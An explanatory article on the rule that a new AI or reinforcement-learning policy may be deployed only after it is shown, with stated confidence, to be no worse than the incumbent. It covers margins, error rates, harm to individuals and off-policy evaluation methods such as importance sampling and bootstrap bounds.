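# Should an AI system have to prove it beats the incumbent before acting?

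## The rule and the ideas needed to state it

One strict rule for deploying AI lets a new system take over a set of decisions only after its developers have shown, with a stated level of confidence, that it will do no worse than whatever makes those decisions now. The current decision-maker may be a program, an earlier model or a person.

The rule comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of past decisions. Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), develops the rule at length and introduces it with a medical example. Doctors already have a way of treating an occasionally fatal disease, and an analysis of their records might suggest a better one. Thomas would call the new treatment plan safe to use if and only if there is a guarantee, with high confidence, that it is at least as good as the current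 one.

Businesses face the same choice. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) observes that a manager will not usually let an untested strategy go live without some guarantee of how it compares with the current one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) points out that in crop management or clinical tests, several years may pass before anyone can judge an outcome. A bad change can do harm throughout that time.

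In this literature, "safe" means only that the new system is unlikely to perform worse than the old one, so either system could still be harmful.

### The terms, and an example

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A doctor's prescribing habits and the controller of a gas turbine are both policies. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. The *incumbent* is the policy in use now. Many papers call it the baseline, or the behaviour policy, because its behaviour produced the data. The *candidate* is the proposed replacement.

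Each run of decisions ends with a total score, the *return*. A policy's *performance* is its expected return, the average over all the runs that could occur. Policies are compared on this average because luck affects any single run.

Suppose a hospital treats a condition with either treatment A or treatment B. The patients are alike, and treatments are assigned at random. Each patient is one run with one decision, and the return is 1 if the treatment succeeds and 0 if it fails, so performance is the success rate. The incumbent assigns A to 90% of patients, while the candidate assigns B to 90%.

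| | Success rate | Incumbent picks it | Candidate picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 60% | 90% of cases | 10% of cases |
| Treatment B | 70% | 10% of cases | 90% of cases |
| Overall success | | 61% | 69% |

The bottom row is a weighted average. For the incumbent it is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.61, and for the candidate it is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.69. A policy that always picked B would do slightly better, at 0.70, but that doesn't affect the decision because the rule compares the candidate only with the incumbent.

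Anyone who could see the whole table would switch at once, but the hospital cannot see the column of success rates. It has *logged data*, the records of the situations, actions and outcomes that arose while the incumbent was deciding. It also knows exactly how often each policy picks each treatment. Prinster and colleagues describe the general case in the same way, with developers who can compute how often a candidate would take each action but do not know how the world responds to those actions.

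The records contain outcomes only for treatments that the incumbent sometimes gives. In each situation, the incumbent's *support* is the set of actions that it takes with probability above zero. Here the support includes both A and B. A third treatment that the hospital never prescribes is outside the support, so a candidate that relied on it would be using a treatment with no recorded outcomes.

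### The rule as a formula

Write ρ for performance. The newest statement of the rule, by Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, has the same form as the earlier ones:

Pr( ρ(candidate) ≥ ρ(incumbent) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

People choose two numbers in the rule. The *margin* ζ (zeta) is how much worse than the incumbent a candidate may be and still count as no worse. The hospital's candidate must reach 61% if ζ = 0, but only 59% if ζ = 0.02. In the second case, the hospital could end up with a slightly worse policy even if everyone follows the rule. Galesloot and colleagues say explicitly that ζ is slack and that an approved policy need not be an improvement. The common shorthand that a new system must "beat" the old one therefore overstates the requirement, because a tie is enough even when ζ = 0.

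The *error rate* δ (delta) is the highest accepted probability of approving a candidate that fails this standard. A common choice is 0.05, which gives a confidence level (1 − δ) of 95%.

The "candidate" in the formula is the policy the procedure returns. If no proposal passes, the procedure returns the incumbent, and the inequality holds because the incumbent is no worse than itself. Equivalently, the probability of approving a policy that falls short of the incumbent by more than ζ must be at most δ.

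*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a slightly more general version, in which the user can choose any number as the minimum performance, on any basis. Setting that number to the incumbent's performance minus ζ gives the rule above. This requires a figure for the incumbent's performance, which a hospital would normally have to estimate too.

### What the probability refers to

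In the formula, "95% confidence" does not mean that the approved system has a 95% chance of being good. The difference matters to anyone who has to sign off a deployment.

The true performance of a given candidate and that of the incumbent are fixed numbers, even if nobody knows them, but the data are random. Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 patients, about 100 of whom received B. If B's true success rate is 70%, it might have worked for 76 of those 100, or for 64, depending on which patients happened to come in. The same procedure could approve the candidate on the first set of records and reject it on the second. The probability in the rule is how often the procedure would go wrong across all the sets of records the hospital might have collected.

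If B instead succeeded only half the time, the incumbent's success rate would be 59% and the candidate's 51%. Every approval would then be a mistake, and a procedure with δ = 0.05 could make that mistake on at most 5% of the possible sets of records. In the original case, where B succeeds 70% of the time, approving this candidate is never a mistake. The hospital does not know which case it is in, so the procedure has to keep to its error rate in both. After an approval, the candidate is either better or worse than the incumbent, and 95% is not the probability of either.

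Thomas reported that this confusion often came up when presenting the work, and gave the example of an executive who asks a researcher for a 95% lower bound on a new policy's performance. The calculation gives 0.8. The researcher can correctly report 0.8 as a 95% confidence lower bound, which means that the method used produces bounds at or below the true value at least 95% of the time. This does not justify reporting that performance will be at least 0.8 with probability 0.95.

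Thomas showed how far apart the two readings can be by imagining a procedure that usually gives no answer but returns some policy with probability δ. It satisfies the rule because the probability that it returns a bad policy is at most δ. But if no available policy can reach the required performance, every policy it returns is bad. Thomas therefore replaced the 2015 paper's name, "high confidence policy improvement", with "safe policy improvement". The old name wrongly implied that the method guaranteed an improvement with high confidence.

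Ordinary procedures show a milder form of the same effect. Suppose that of 1,000 proposals, 900 are worse than their incumbents and 100 are better. A test that uses its full 5% error allowance approves 45 of the bad ones. If it also catches 80% of the good ones, it approves 80 of those, so 36% of its 125 approvals are bad even though it kept to its error rate. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) reached a similar figure for scientific research, finding that people who announce a discovery at the usual 5% threshold will be wrong at least 30% of the time. The share of bad approvals depends heavily on how good the proposals were to begin with, and δ contains no information about that.

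Calculating a probability for one particular policy is possible, but it requires an extra assumption. The guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that the calculation needs a prior distribution, which describes how likely the various possible truths were before the data came in. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian criterion of this kind. They hold the data fixed and let the probability range over the environments that could have produced them. Their inequality contains the same ζ and δ and looks almost identical, so a reader has to check whether a paper treats the data or the environment as random. The usual reading, and the one in Thomas's work, is that the data are random.

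Training does not reliably prevent this confusion. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found such misreadings in every group. A board that hears "95% confidence" before a deployment will probably take it as a statement about the system in front of it. It is actually a limit on a long-run frequency. If the board used the procedure for many decisions, at most about 5% of the runs would end with a policy in charge that fails the standard. This limit is still useful, particularly to an organisation that replaces its systems often.

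The limit also depends on the future resembling the past. Thomas gave the example of treatment records collected before a mutation made some bacteria resistant to a drug. A procedure that relied on those records would overestimate how well the drug works, and no choice of δ would correct the error.

### When the evidence falls short

Thomas's procedures return either a policy or the message "No Solution Found", in which case the incumbent stays in place.

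The message can appear because the candidate is worse or because there are too few records to tell. In the hospital, the candidate is better by eight percentage points. If only a handful of past patients received B, the procedure will probably fail to establish this, and for as long as the incumbent stays, about eight more patients in every hundred will have an unsuccessful treatment than would under the candidate. The rule puts the burden of proof on the candidate and accepts these extra failures. Whether it should depends partly on how bad the incumbent is, since falling back on the incumbent protects patients only if its results are tolerable.

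The default also lets a useless algorithm satisfy the rule. An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" never approves a bad policy, and Thomas conceded that building a safe algorithm is therefore neither hard nor especially interesting. The hard part is approving good candidates often while staying within the allowed error rate. Two procedures with the same δ can differ enormously in how often they approve good candidates, so δ alone is a poor guide to which one a hospital should want.

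### Where the rule comes from

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a learning program could be guaranteed to improve some measure of performance at every step, and found that the standard methods fell short. Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, offered such a guarantee but assumed that the program could restart from situations drawn at will, which is not possible with hospital patients. Thomas also found that, on a small grid-navigation problem, it needed more data to make a single change than the dissertation's methods needed to get close to the best policy, though Kakade and Langford had never meant it as a practical safety device. The 2015 work, comprising the dissertation, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* and a companion paper on judging new policies from old records, let users set the guarantee by choosing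 a performance floor and δ. Petrik and colleagues then built the comparison with the incumbent into the search for a new policy, so that a program could keep the incumbent's choices in some situations and change them in others. In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science*, let the user define which behaviour to limit, with doing worse than the incumbent as one of many possibilities. They named this family of algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character.

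Recent work has brought these ideas to language models and added further guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applied the 2019 framework to models that learn from people's judgements of their answers. The algorithm limits the expected harmfulness of the responses and again returns "No Solution Found" when it cannot establish that the limit holds. Prinster and colleagues use data from a trusted policy to decide how far a new one may depart from it, and they cap average harm instead of comparing the new policy with the incumbent. Galesloot and colleagues keep the comparison and separately restrict actions that carry too high a risk of leading to states the user has marked as unsafe.

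## What it means to be no worse than the incumbent

The rule compares two averages and allows any shortfall up to the margin. Both are choices, and people who chose differently could reach the opposite verdict on the same candidate.

### Better, not much worse, or good enough

*Superiority* means that the candidate performs better than the incumbent. *Non-inferiority*, the standard in the rule, means that it is not worse by more than the margin. An *absolute threshold* is a fixed level that the candidate must reach regardless of how the incumbent performs. Suppose that a candidate succeeds in 70% of cases, the margin is 5 percentage points, the threshold is 65% and, for now, everyone knows the true rates.

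| Incumbent's success rate | Candidate superior? | Candidate non-inferior? | Candidate above 65%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 72% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | No | No | Yes |

With a threshold of 75%, every entry in the last column would become "No". The candidate in the top row would then be unacceptable despite being ten points better than the incumbent. The incumbent would fail too, so the threshold gives no reason to keep it either.

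*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical AI before deployment, relies on absolute thresholds. One of them limits the gap between patient groups to 0.05 in AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks people who have a condition above people who don't. Because this threshold compares the groups with each other and not with their results under the incumbent, a model could fail it despite serving every group better than the incumbent, if the gains were uneven. A model could also meet this particular limit by serving all groups equally badly.

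In practice nobody knows the true rates, so a test has to use a confidence interval for the difference between the two systems. Under the European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the whole 95% interval for the new treatment's advantage must lie above zero to show superiority, but only above minus the margin to show non-inferiority. Only an error at the lower end of the interval can make a treatment pass wrongly, so the error rate is 2.5%, or δ = 0.025.

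A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows the difference between being no worse than the incumbent and beating it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual reading by two radiologists with a system in which AI helped with detection and decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. The trial randomised 105,934 women. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after screening has missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The margin allowed a rate up to 20% higher, so the AI-supported system was non-inferior, though it would have failed with a margin of 15%. The trial did not show that it was superior on this outcome, because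 the interval includes 1.

A system can pass even when the evidence shows that it is worse than the incumbent. If the confidence interval for its deficit runs from 1 to 4 points and the margin is 5, the system is worse because the whole interval is above zero, but it passes because the whole interval is below 5. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), includes such a case.

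### Choosing the margin

Drug regulators usually ask for non-inferiority trials when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. Their main aim is to show that the new drug works at all. Because the margin has to serve that aim first, the FDA chooses it in two steps. Its guidance illustrates them with streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack.

Earlier trials against placebo had found that streptokinase cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. A new drug that lost more than 2.1 points of this benefit might have been no better than placebo, so 2.1 was the largest margin that made sense. The FDA then decided on clinical grounds that a replacement should lose no more than half of that 2.1-point benefit, which reduced the margin to 1.05 points. A trial of a newer drug, reteplase, ruled out an increase in deaths of that size, and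 the FDA approved it.

The same ceiling makes sense for software. If a hospital's triage program raises the success rate by only 3 points over having no program, a replacement could pass a test with a 5-point margin and still be worse than having no program. Developers therefore need to know how much the incumbent improves the success rate, as well as the rate itself.

Preserving half of the benefit is harder to defend as a general formula. If a treatment saves 40 patients in every 100, keeping half of its effect would permit 20 extra deaths. EMA accordingly says that a fraction alone does not justify a margin clinically, and that the justification must address what the loss would mean for patients. It also says that sponsors should not choose a margin on the grounds that a trial of feasible size could meet it. Sponsors who cannot run a trial large enough for a justified margin should admit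 that they cannot demonstrate the standard. They should also fix the margin in advance, since a later change may be made to fit the data.

The FDA allows for a wider margin if the new drug has been shown to have other advantages, such as being safer. EMA does not let sponsors widen the margin at the planning stage because of advantages they only expect, and prefers to weigh proven advantages after the trial. EMA's approach seems better for AI systems, whose main attraction is often that they are cheaper or faster. It keeps the loss in performance visible, so someone has to decide whether the savings are worth it. Even a margin that is acceptable once may not be acceptable every time, because small losses can add up over many replacements.

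A badly run test makes non-inferiority easier to show. Suppose a candidate is 8 points worse than the incumbent, but staff override it in a quarter of the test cases and do what the incumbent would have done. The measured deficit shrinks to 6 points, so the candidate appears to qualify if the allowed margin is 7 points. In a superiority trial, the same flaw would usually hide a real improvement. The FDA warns that analysts can seldom correct for a trial's poor quality afterwards.

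### Averages and groups

A candidate system can do better than the incumbent on average and still do worse for some people. Suppose that, of 100 people split evenly into two groups, the incumbent succeeds for 60 and the candidate for 70.

| Successes | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (50 people) | 12 | 27 |
| Group 2 (50 people) | 48 | 43 |
| Everyone | 60 | 70 |

The candidate easily passes when judged on the average. It fails if no group may lose more than 5 points, because the success rate in group 2 falls from 96% to 86%.

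Software companies already combine standards in a similar way. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the system at Spotify. A change must be superior on at least one measure of success and non-inferior on every "guardrail", a measure that the company does not want to worsen. An experiment meant to increase music listening might have podcast listening as a guardrail. A hospital could use each patient group's success rate as a guardrail.

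### How many people the better system harms

Group results still don't show what happens to individuals. A person counts as harmed if the incumbent would have succeeded for them and the candidate would fail. In the example, the candidate fails for 30 people, so it harms at most 30. It may harm none, because it could succeed for the same 60 people as the incumbent and for 10 more.

| Out of 100 people | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
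|---|---|---|
| Succeed under both | 60 | 30 |
| Succeed only under the candidate | 10 | 40 |
| Succeed only under the incumbent (harmed) | 0 | 30 |
| Fail under both | 30 | 0 |

Both columns produce the same 60 and 70 successes, as would any number of people harmed between those two cases. In general, if the incumbent succeeds at rate p and the candidate at rate q, the share harmed lies between max(0, p − q) and min(p, 1 − q). A larger trial does not narrow this range, because each person gets only one system and nobody observes both outcomes for the same person.

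Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that these bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions, and showed how to narrow them using what is known about each person. The method applies the bounds within each group and adds the results. In the example, between 0 and 12 people are harmed in group 1 and between 5 and 7 in group 2. The total is therefore between 5 and 19, so the candidate must harm someone.

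Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on job counselling for unemployed people. Moving them from private to public counselling slightly increased the average rate of re-employment within six months. The averages alone were consistent with the change harming nobody. But once the analysis accounted for participants' characteristics, even the lower confidence bound on the share harmed was above zero, though the analysis could not identify who was harmed. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to separate the harm a treatment does directly from the harm it does through an intermediate effect.

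A developer could go further and make harm to individuals the standard. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) motivates this with a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Treating everyone improves the average outcome, but harming 40% of the group may be unacceptable. The paper's method keeps each new person on the status quo unless there is strong enough evidence that the treatment will not harm them, and it limits the overall probability of harm to a level the user picks.

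One of two serious objections to using this standard as a veto concerns chance. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies cases where the outcome remains partly random even when every cause is known. The basic bounds stay the same, but the meaning of "harmed" changes. Suppose all 100 people are alike, and each has a 60% chance of success with the incumbent and an independent 70% chance with the candidate. The expected share harmed, meaning those who would succeed with the incumbent but fail with the candidate, is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. Rejecting the candidate because of that 18% would leave everyone with a 60% chance of success instead of 70%.

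The other objection is that a count of people harmed ignores how badly each one is harmed. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three options for tuberculosis patients. Strong antibiotics help at least as many people as they harm compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics do the same compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds of patients compared with no treatment. A hospital that approved each change by this measure would end up worse off, by the same measure, than when it started. Comparing average scores avoids such circles, but someone must then decide how much each outcome is worth. The paper shows that different reasonable-looking scores can reverse the ranking of the three options.

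Despite these objections, the fraction harmed is still useful as a warning. A high lower bound on it is a good reason to find out which groups are worse off and whether they could stay with the incumbent.

### False approval and false refusal

Once people have settled on a standard, the procedure can err by approving a candidate that fails it (a *false approval*) or refusing one that meets it (a *false refusal*). The error rate δ limits only false approvals.

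Suppose long experience puts the incumbent's success rate at 60%, the margin is zero, and a hospital tries the candidate on 50 people. The hospital will approve the candidate if it succeeds for at least 37 of them. A candidate whose true success rate is just under 60% gets that many successes about 3% of the time, which satisfies δ = 0.05. A candidate whose true rate is 70% is still rejected 67% of the time. Lowering δ to 0.01 raises the requirement to 39 successes, and the hospital then rejects the better candidate 86% of the time.

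Adding requirements has a similar effect. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) explains that extra guardrails cannot make approval more likely, because a change has to pass all of them, but they do block more good changes. If a good candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes them all only 35% of the time. The paper also points out that a strict limit on false approvals makes most sense when they do much more harm than missed improvements. That is more plausible for a surgical robot than for a system that chooses playlists.

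### A better average with a rare disaster

Suppose the candidate succeeds in 70% of cases and the incumbent in 60%, but the candidate causes a death in one of every 10,000 cases and the incumbent never does. Whether approving the candidate is a mistake depends on the standard used to compare them.

If the return is 1 for success and 0 for anything else, a death counts the same as an ordinary failure and the candidate passes. If a death scores −500, the candidate's average return is about 0.70 − 500/10,000 = 0.65, which still beats the incumbent's 0.60. The candidate produces 1,000 extra successes and one death in every 10,000 cases, so with a margin of zero it passes on average return unless a death counts for more than 1,000 successes.

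The result reverses if we compare only the worst 1% of cases, where the incumbent's average return is 0 and the candidate's is −5. Comparing results by group might reverse it too. If all the deaths fell among the 1% of people with a particular condition, that group's average would drop by 5. Counting the people harmed would barely reflect the deaths, because they add at most 0.01 percentage points to the share of people harmed, which could already be as high as 30%.

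The most direct remedy is for the user to set a separate limit on deaths. The limit has to be an absolute number, because 20% above a rate of zero is still zero. If it were one death in 100,000 cases, this candidate would fail, and δ would cap the probability of approving it by mistake. Without such a limit, the hospital could approve the candidate based on its average and stay within δ. The hospital might not know about the danger, since a trial of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing no deaths. Showing that deaths are rarer than one in 100,000 would take far more than 1,000 cases, so a hospital that ran only a small trial would also have to refuse candidates that never cause deaths.

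## Testing a new policy on records of the old one

A trial lets the candidate make decisions for real people before anyone has shown it is good enough. *Off-policy evaluation* avoids this by estimating the candidate's performance from data the incumbent produced. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is easier than finding the best policy, because the data only have to cover what one candidate would do.

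### Reweighting the records

Suppose the hospital's 1,000 records match the true success rates exactly. Treatment A succeeded for 540 of the 900 patients who received it, and B succeeded for 70 of the other 100. The incumbent's success rate is the plain average, 61%. The candidate would have given B to nine times as many patients and A to one-ninth as many, so each B record should be weighted by nine and each A record by one-ninth.

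These multipliers are *importance weights*, and the method is *importance sampling*. Each weight is the probability of the recorded action under the candidate divided by its probability under the incumbent:

- Treatment A: 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9
- Treatment B: 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

The hospital multiplies each patient's return by the weight and averages over all 1,000 patients:

(540 × 1/9 + 70 × 9) / 1,000 = (60 + 630) / 1,000 = 0.69

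This is the candidate's true success rate, although no patient was treated under the candidate. The method works because the incumbent's probabilities cancel out. The incumbent chooses treatment B with probability 0.1, and each of those cases is weighted by 0.9/0.1, so on average B contributes 0.9 times its success rate, as it would under the candidate. The method requires no assumptions about how the treatments work, provided the incumbent has some chance of taking each action that the candidate might take. If a run contains several decisions, its weight is the product of their ratios, so weights can become extreme.

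Real records would not match the true rates exactly, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the 100 patients who received B. Each success with B adds 0.9 percentage points to it, while each success with A adds about 0.01. If B had worked for 76 of those patients, the estimate would have been 74.4%, and with 64 successes it would have been 63.6%. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, is 7.2 points. A trial of the candidate on 1,000 patients would have a standard error of 1.5 points, and a trial on about 41 patients would be as precise as the 1,000 records.

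### From an estimate to a lower bound

To apply the rule with δ = 0.05, the hospital uses *high-confidence off-policy evaluation* to compute a 95% lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the incumbent's records. It approves the candidate if the bound is at least the incumbent's performance minus the margin.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound. It subtracts b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) from the estimate, where n is the number of records and b is the largest possible weighted return. In the hospital b is 9, so the deduction is 35 points and the bound is only 34%. In a direct trial of the same size, b would be 1 and the deduction under 4 points, so most of the hospital's deduction comes from the weights. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that guarantees for importance sampling need a limit on the weights as well as on the returns.

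The empirical Bernstein inequality accounts for how much the weighted returns vary, which raises the hospital's bound to 42%. That is still far below the incumbent's 61%, so the hospital would refuse a candidate that is eight points better.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh studied a much more extreme case in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). In the mountain-car problem, a standard test for reinforcement learning, an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. With 20 decisions in each run, a weighted return could in principle exceed a billion, but the largest in 100,000 runs was about 316.

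Their solution was to cap the weighted returns by replacing every value above some number c with c. This can only lower the true average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the candidate's performance. When every run has the same cap, the bound is:

average capped value − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n)

V is the sample variance of the capped values. Lowering the cap shrinks the first deduction but discards more of the candidate's real performance. The best cap in the mountain-car data was around 100. Choosing the cap using the same records that produce the bound would invalidate the guarantee, so Thomas and colleagues chose it using one-twentieth of the runs and calculated the bound from the rest.

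They compared their bound with three older ones on the same 100,000 runs. Returns were on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average weighted return was 0.191.

| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Capped weighted returns | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Since no policy can score below 0, the last two bounds contain no information. Anderson's bound does much better because it depends on the largest value observed rather than the largest possible one. But it requires all the data to come from a single incumbent.

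Capping works well here because enormous values are possible but almost never occur. It would not help the hospital, where 7% of the records have a weighted return of 9, so a cap of 5 would reduce the average from 69% to 41%.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a bound of this kind a "safety certificate" and adds that the weighted returns must not be negative. If they can be, users must first shift and rescale the returns using a known minimum. This makes policies harder to compare when rare disasters have very low scores. If a death scores −500 and a success scores 1, the eight-point gap between the hospital's two policies shrinks to 0.00016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detecting such a small gap would take an enormous number of records.

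Thomas and colleagues also tested their bound on advertising, using a simulator built from a large company's website records. The policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times for each user. The incumbent earned an average of 0.0765 clicks per user and the candidate 0.086, about 12% more. The 95% lower bound took about 2 million runs to reach 0.077, just above the incumbent's performance. They acknowledge that such a small guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching. Three million more runs raised the bound to 0.0803. They then deployed the candidate in the simulator for another million runs, after which the caption gives a bound of "0.81", evidently a misprint for 0.081.

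They also ran the calculation in reverse to find the confidence level for every possible performance floor. The paper says the resulting curve bounds the probability of various degrees of deterioration, but this misreads confidence in the way Thomas's dissertation warns against.

### One candidate, one test

A lower bound can judge a candidate, but someone still has to find one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the other 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues, combines the two tasks:

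1. Put one-fifth of the records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate.
3. Calculate a lower bound on that candidate's performance from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the required level. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

In step 2, the program uses the training set to predict each policy's lower bound in the test, because a policy that looks excellent may differ too much from the incumbent for the test set to confirm its quality. Among the policies predicted to pass, the program chooses the one with the highest estimated performance. If none is predicted to pass, it chooses the one with the highest predicted bound.

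With few training records, the search tends to pick a policy that fits chance patterns in those records and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduced this risk by searching only among mixtures of the incumbent and a new policy. In the hospital, an even mixture of the incumbent and the candidate would give B to half the patients. The largest weight would fall from 9 to 5, but the improvement would also fall from eight points to four. In the mountain-car problem, using mixtures reduced the number of runs needed for a guaranteed improvement from 900 to 400.

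The program can compare any number of policies on the training set, but it may run the final test on only one. Suppose the hospital instead tested 20 candidates, all slightly worse than the incumbent, with a 5% chance of wrongly approving each. If the tests were independent, at least one bad candidate would pass 64% of the time. Tests on the same records are not independent, but the chance of approving at least one bad candidate is still at most the number of candidates times δ. With 20 candidates and a δ of 5%, that limit is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Thomas and colleagues make the same point with two candidates, where the error rate can reach 2δ.

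Developers can easily break this requirement by accident. If they receive "No Solution Found", adjust the candidate and run it on the same test set, they have tested two candidates. Even if they think of the second as a repaired version of the first, testing it creates another chance of passing by luck.

One remedy is to divide δ among the candidates, so that each of the 20 has an error rate of 0.25%. In the capped bound, this increases the deduction for variance by about 35%. That may be acceptable for 20 candidates, but a program that adjusts a policy continuously can consider far too many for this to work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a 2024 method that uses a logarithm to reduce extreme weights smoothly and gives bounds that remain valid when the same data help to select the policy.

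### Exact and approximate bounds

The capped bound is *exact*, meaning that its error rate cannot exceed δ, however few records there are, as long as the runs are independent and the future resembles the past. In practice its error rate is often far below δ. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues drew between 20 and 2,000 values from a distribution with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns, and repeated this 100,000 times. The capped bound was never above the true average, although an error rate of 5% was allowed. A bound this cautious will reject many good candidates.

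Thomas and colleagues also tried two approximate methods. The *t-test* treats the average weighted return as normally distributed, which is reasonable when there are enough records. The *bootstrap* builds 2,000 imitation data sets by drawing from the real records with replacement, and uses the variation between them to calculate the bound. In the same experiment, the bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at every sample size, while the t-test's started lower and rose towards 5% as the number of records grew. They call both methods "semi-safe" because their assumptions are reasonable but not strictly true, so the error rate can exceed δ.

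The approximate methods need much less data. When the researchers ran the whole procedure repeatedly, collecting more data as it went, the bootstrap version could approve improvements after as few as 50 runs. Error rates for every version of the method were zero in a small grid-navigation problem and in the advertising problem, and below 0.6% in the mountain-car problem. These results are limited evidence of safety, because the researchers repeated the advertising experiment only ten times and because a search that mostly proposes real improvements leaves the safety test few chances to make a mistake.

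*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) also reports that bootstrap methods could exceed the 5% error allowance when they had only two runs of data. The bootstrap with importance sampling was overconfident until the researchers rescaled the returns to between 0 and 1. In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues used the records to build a model of the environment and generated the imitation data from that model. This usually gave narrower intervals. But in a problem where a program has to cross a grid without falling off a cliff, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 72% of the time with 50 runs, 86% with 100 and 95% with 500.

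Resampling whole runs did better in the cliff problem, with 93% coverage from 50 runs, but the average interval was 944 points wide, compared with 3.5 points from 500 runs. Neither method could support a decision with 50 runs, and the narrower interval was more dangerous because it was wrong more often. An organisation that uses an approximate bound should therefore test the bound's error rate in simulations with about as many records as it has. *Bootstrapping with Models* recommends exact bounds when safety must be strictly guaranteed and there is enough data to use them.

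### Reducing the noise with predictions

Part of the noise in importance sampling comes from chance variation in who received which treatment. Suppose 110 patients happened to receive B instead of 100, with 77 successes, and 890 received A, with 534 successes. The success rates are still 70% and 60%, but the estimate for the candidate rises to 75.2%. *Weighted importance sampling*, also known as self-normalisation, divides by the sum of the weights (1,089) instead of the number of patients (1,000), which brings the estimate back to 69.1%.

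With few records, weighted importance sampling is biased towards the incumbent's performance. *Bootstrapping with Models* argues that this bias is harmless when testing whether the candidate beats the incumbent, because it cannot make a worse candidate look better than the incumbent. The argument fails if the test allows the candidate to be worse by some margin. A candidate that is five points worse should fail a test with a two-point margin, but it could pass if the bias moved its estimate to within two points of the incumbent's performance.

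An evaluator can also subtract a constant from every return before weighting it and add the constant back at the end. Jeunen and Gupta proved in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) that, with enough data, the best constant gives an error no larger than that of self-normalisation. They still consider self-normalisation a convenient default for very small samples. In the hospital, either method reduces the standard error from 7.2 points to 4.1.

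A *doubly robust estimator* replaces the constant with a prediction for each situation and action. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method from single decisions to sequences. For a single decision, the estimate is:

predicted performance + average of [weight × (actual return − predicted return)]

Suppose a model correctly predicts a 60% success rate for A but predicts 65% for B, which is five points too low. Its prediction for the candidate is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 64.5%. In the original 1,000 records, B succeeded 70 times where the model predicted 65. The correction for those five extra successes is 5 × 9 / 1,000, or 4.5 points, which raises the estimate to 69%.

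The name refers to the two ways the method can succeed. If the weights are right, the correction removes the model's errors on average, and if the model is right, errors in the weights don't bias the estimate. The model must be fitted on different records from those used for the correction. A procedure that already has separate training and test sets can use the training set both to produce the candidate policy and to fit the model.

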